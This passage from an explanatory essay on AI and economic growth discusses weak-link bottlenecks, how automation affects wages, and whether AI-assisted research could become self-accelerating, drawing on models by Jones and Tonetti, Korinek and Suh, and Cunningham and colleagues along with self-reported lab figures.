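| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (their figure for all mental work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
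| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

With *σ* at 0.3, unlimited mental work would raise output by only about a fifth. The gain is this small partly because the calculation holds all other work fixed, but in practice many of the people whom machines replaced would move to the remaining tasks. The table also shows how much the results depend on *σ*, especially near the end of the list.

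The historical evidence for weak links is suggestive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth through 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate falls to 57% if *σ* is 0.1. It also relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

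They then simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. They compare three scenarios: machines take over every task, machines never take over the last 3%, or the share left to people shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth is almost identical in all three for the next 75 years, so an economy with a limit on automation could look the same as one without a limit for that whole period.

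In a paper they mark as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti model what happens if machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. In the model, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must stop being realistic before then. If such tasks do remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

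*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner. A company needs nearly every link to work, while someone using AI to attack the financial system may need to break only one.

### Does growth need the remaining tasks?

Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to differences in how seriously people take the bottlenecks that essential tasks create.

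The blogger Bayesian Investor heard a talk by Jones and explained in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) why Jones's forecasts seemed too low. In the fastest scenario Jones presented, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. Bayesian Investor accepts that people may keep some work, such as caring for dementia patients or playing sports, but doubts that industry needs any of it to expand. He expects the weak links after 2030 to be mostly things like energy.

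*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) similarly uses a formal model to separate bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work, which is everything else. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. For example, audiences might always prefer human actors, but this wouldn't slow growth in the rest of the economy.

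In this model, wages approach the cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work. If a machine that can replace a worker costs $5 an hour to run, the worker can't expect to earn much more than that. Labor's share of national income falls toward zero because output keeps growing with computing power.

Restrepo's conclusion depends on his assumption that AI can do all the bottleneck work. People who expect a ceiling disagree with that assumption, but his distinction is useful even to them. If automation stopped at 95% of tasks, the effects would depend heavily on whether the last 5% were acting or repairing power lines.

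### Wages near the end of the list

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested that someone who does the last 1% of a job should earn more and more, because everything else depends on them, until a machine takes over that 1% too and their pay collapses. He added that this applies only to people who are hard to replace. Radiologists train for years, whereas a robotaxi company can easily find people to sit in its cars.

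In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when automation raises wages and when it lowers them. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine needs for each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

How far automation goes depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines reach it at a definite date and automation is complete. If there is no maximum, machines never automate every task, and people keep valuable work indefinitely if the number of tasks falls slowly enough as complexity rises.

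Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, and lowers them by sending displaced workers to compete for the remaining tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, wages first rise and then fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, but by the time machines can do 91%, wages are about 85% below their peak.

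So wages can collapse long before the last task is automated, contrary to Patel's suggestion, mainly because any worker in this example can do any of the remaining tasks. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, their results can look more like what Patel suggests, with a shrinking group of stars earning ever more while most workers lose out.

Investment can prevent the collapse, because more machinery makes human work scarcer by comparison. If task complexity has no maximum, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant ratio each year in their model. With the values they chose for their simulations, their formulas give these results:

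| Share of tasks that only people can do | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| Halves every 69 years | Grow about 2% a year |
| Halves every 7.7 years | Grow about 18% a year |
| Halves every 5 years | Grow about 8% a year |
| Halves in under 3.9 years | Collapse and then stagnate |
| Reaches zero on a definite date | Collapse and then stagnate |

The first row is their business-as-usual scenario. The exact figures depend on values they picked for illustration, but the pattern shows that an endless supply of human tasks doesn't protect wages if machines automate them too quickly.

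Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which full automation takes 20 years. Wages collapse, but output eventually grows by 18% a year, with almost all the income going to the owners of machines. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks. Wages in that case collapse within a few years and start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. If minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage of minerals holds back investment. Societies could keep wages up by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even if machines could do them. Nobody has measured the distribution of task complexity, so we can't use the model to predict which scenario to expect.

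### Faster tasks and finished work

If weak links matter, AI should speed up parts of a job much more than the whole. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this in software, where AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up formula implies that coding had taken up about 36% of the work on a release. Even instant coding would then make releases only 1.56 times as fast. This is a rough estimate, since the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase found (180%) and more activity doesn't always mean faster work.

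*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects. Human judges decided that a client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of them. In the MIT study of workplace tasks, which covered models from about the same period, managers could have used 60% of the answers without edits.

Both results could be right, because every part of a project has to work. If a project has seven independent parts and an agent has a 60% chance of getting each one right, the agent will complete the project 2.8% of the time. At 90% per part, it will complete the project 48% of the time. The 2.5% score is a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

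### How much faster is AI research?

AI research also consists of many tasks, and speeding it up could bring progress on everything else sooner. AI companies report that the way they work has changed rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff first used chatbots for short pieces of code and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, repeats its main figures on code. Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on programming agents, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collects other measurements.

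All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | From under 5% to over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research and development "led" by Claude | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
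| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity with Claude | About 4 times as high | Anthropic |
| Technical workers' estimates of their productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Workers in a METR survey |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on programming agents | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

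None of these figures directly measures the pace of research. If Anthropic's researchers only wrote code, automating 80% of it could make them five times as fast. But if coding takes a third of their time, the same automation saves about 27% of their total time and makes them only 1.36 times as fast.

The share of work that Claude leads, 26%, suggests a similar limit. Even if that work took no human time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, and people still supervise it. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the process with no human time. Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress has not doubled in a sustained way is therefore compatible with its high figures for code.

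Computing power may be one of the main constraints. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A researcher who can write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the chips to run it. Adding chips may also get harder, as local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

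### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep speeding up progress without more people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The loop alone doesn't guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's score by one point through better algorithms alone requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, meaning they need less computing power for the same result. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so effort has to rise by about 15% for each 15% gain in efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. If each one-point improvement in AI adds more than 15% to research effort by itself, progress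 accelerates.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated. That comes to about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about ten times as productive.

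They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If productivity only doubled, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain would be about 4% per point. Even if engineers did become four times as productive, research as a whole would gain less, because it also needs computing power. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, the gain falls from 9% per point to about 3%.

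But the threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. With everything else unchanged, that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation also leaves out a second loop, in which better AI brings in more money to spend on chips.

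In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calculation "very loose" and said that nobody could rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The note's two authors work at METR and also co-wrote the paper. They want AI companies to publish more of the data that would settle the question, such as how much they spend on running AI for research compared with what they spend on people and experiments.

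An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI keeps improving only one of them. Training can never become more than twice as efficient, because the other process still uses half the original computing power. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones.

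METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, though it called the estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. By that estimate, people could have gained about 4% for the same money, but the models made only small contributions. Contestants had already found many of the easier improvements, and METR ran the test before GPT-6 Astra came out.

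AI might also get much better at research that a computer can check, such as making an algorithm run faster, without improving as quickly at work that needs judgment or scarce data. The rest of the economy would then benefit much less from the faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likelier in the near term than a speed-up in every ability. But they point out that such a system might discover a more general improvement, such as a way for AI to learn from a few examples while it works. That would help with many of the tasks people still do.
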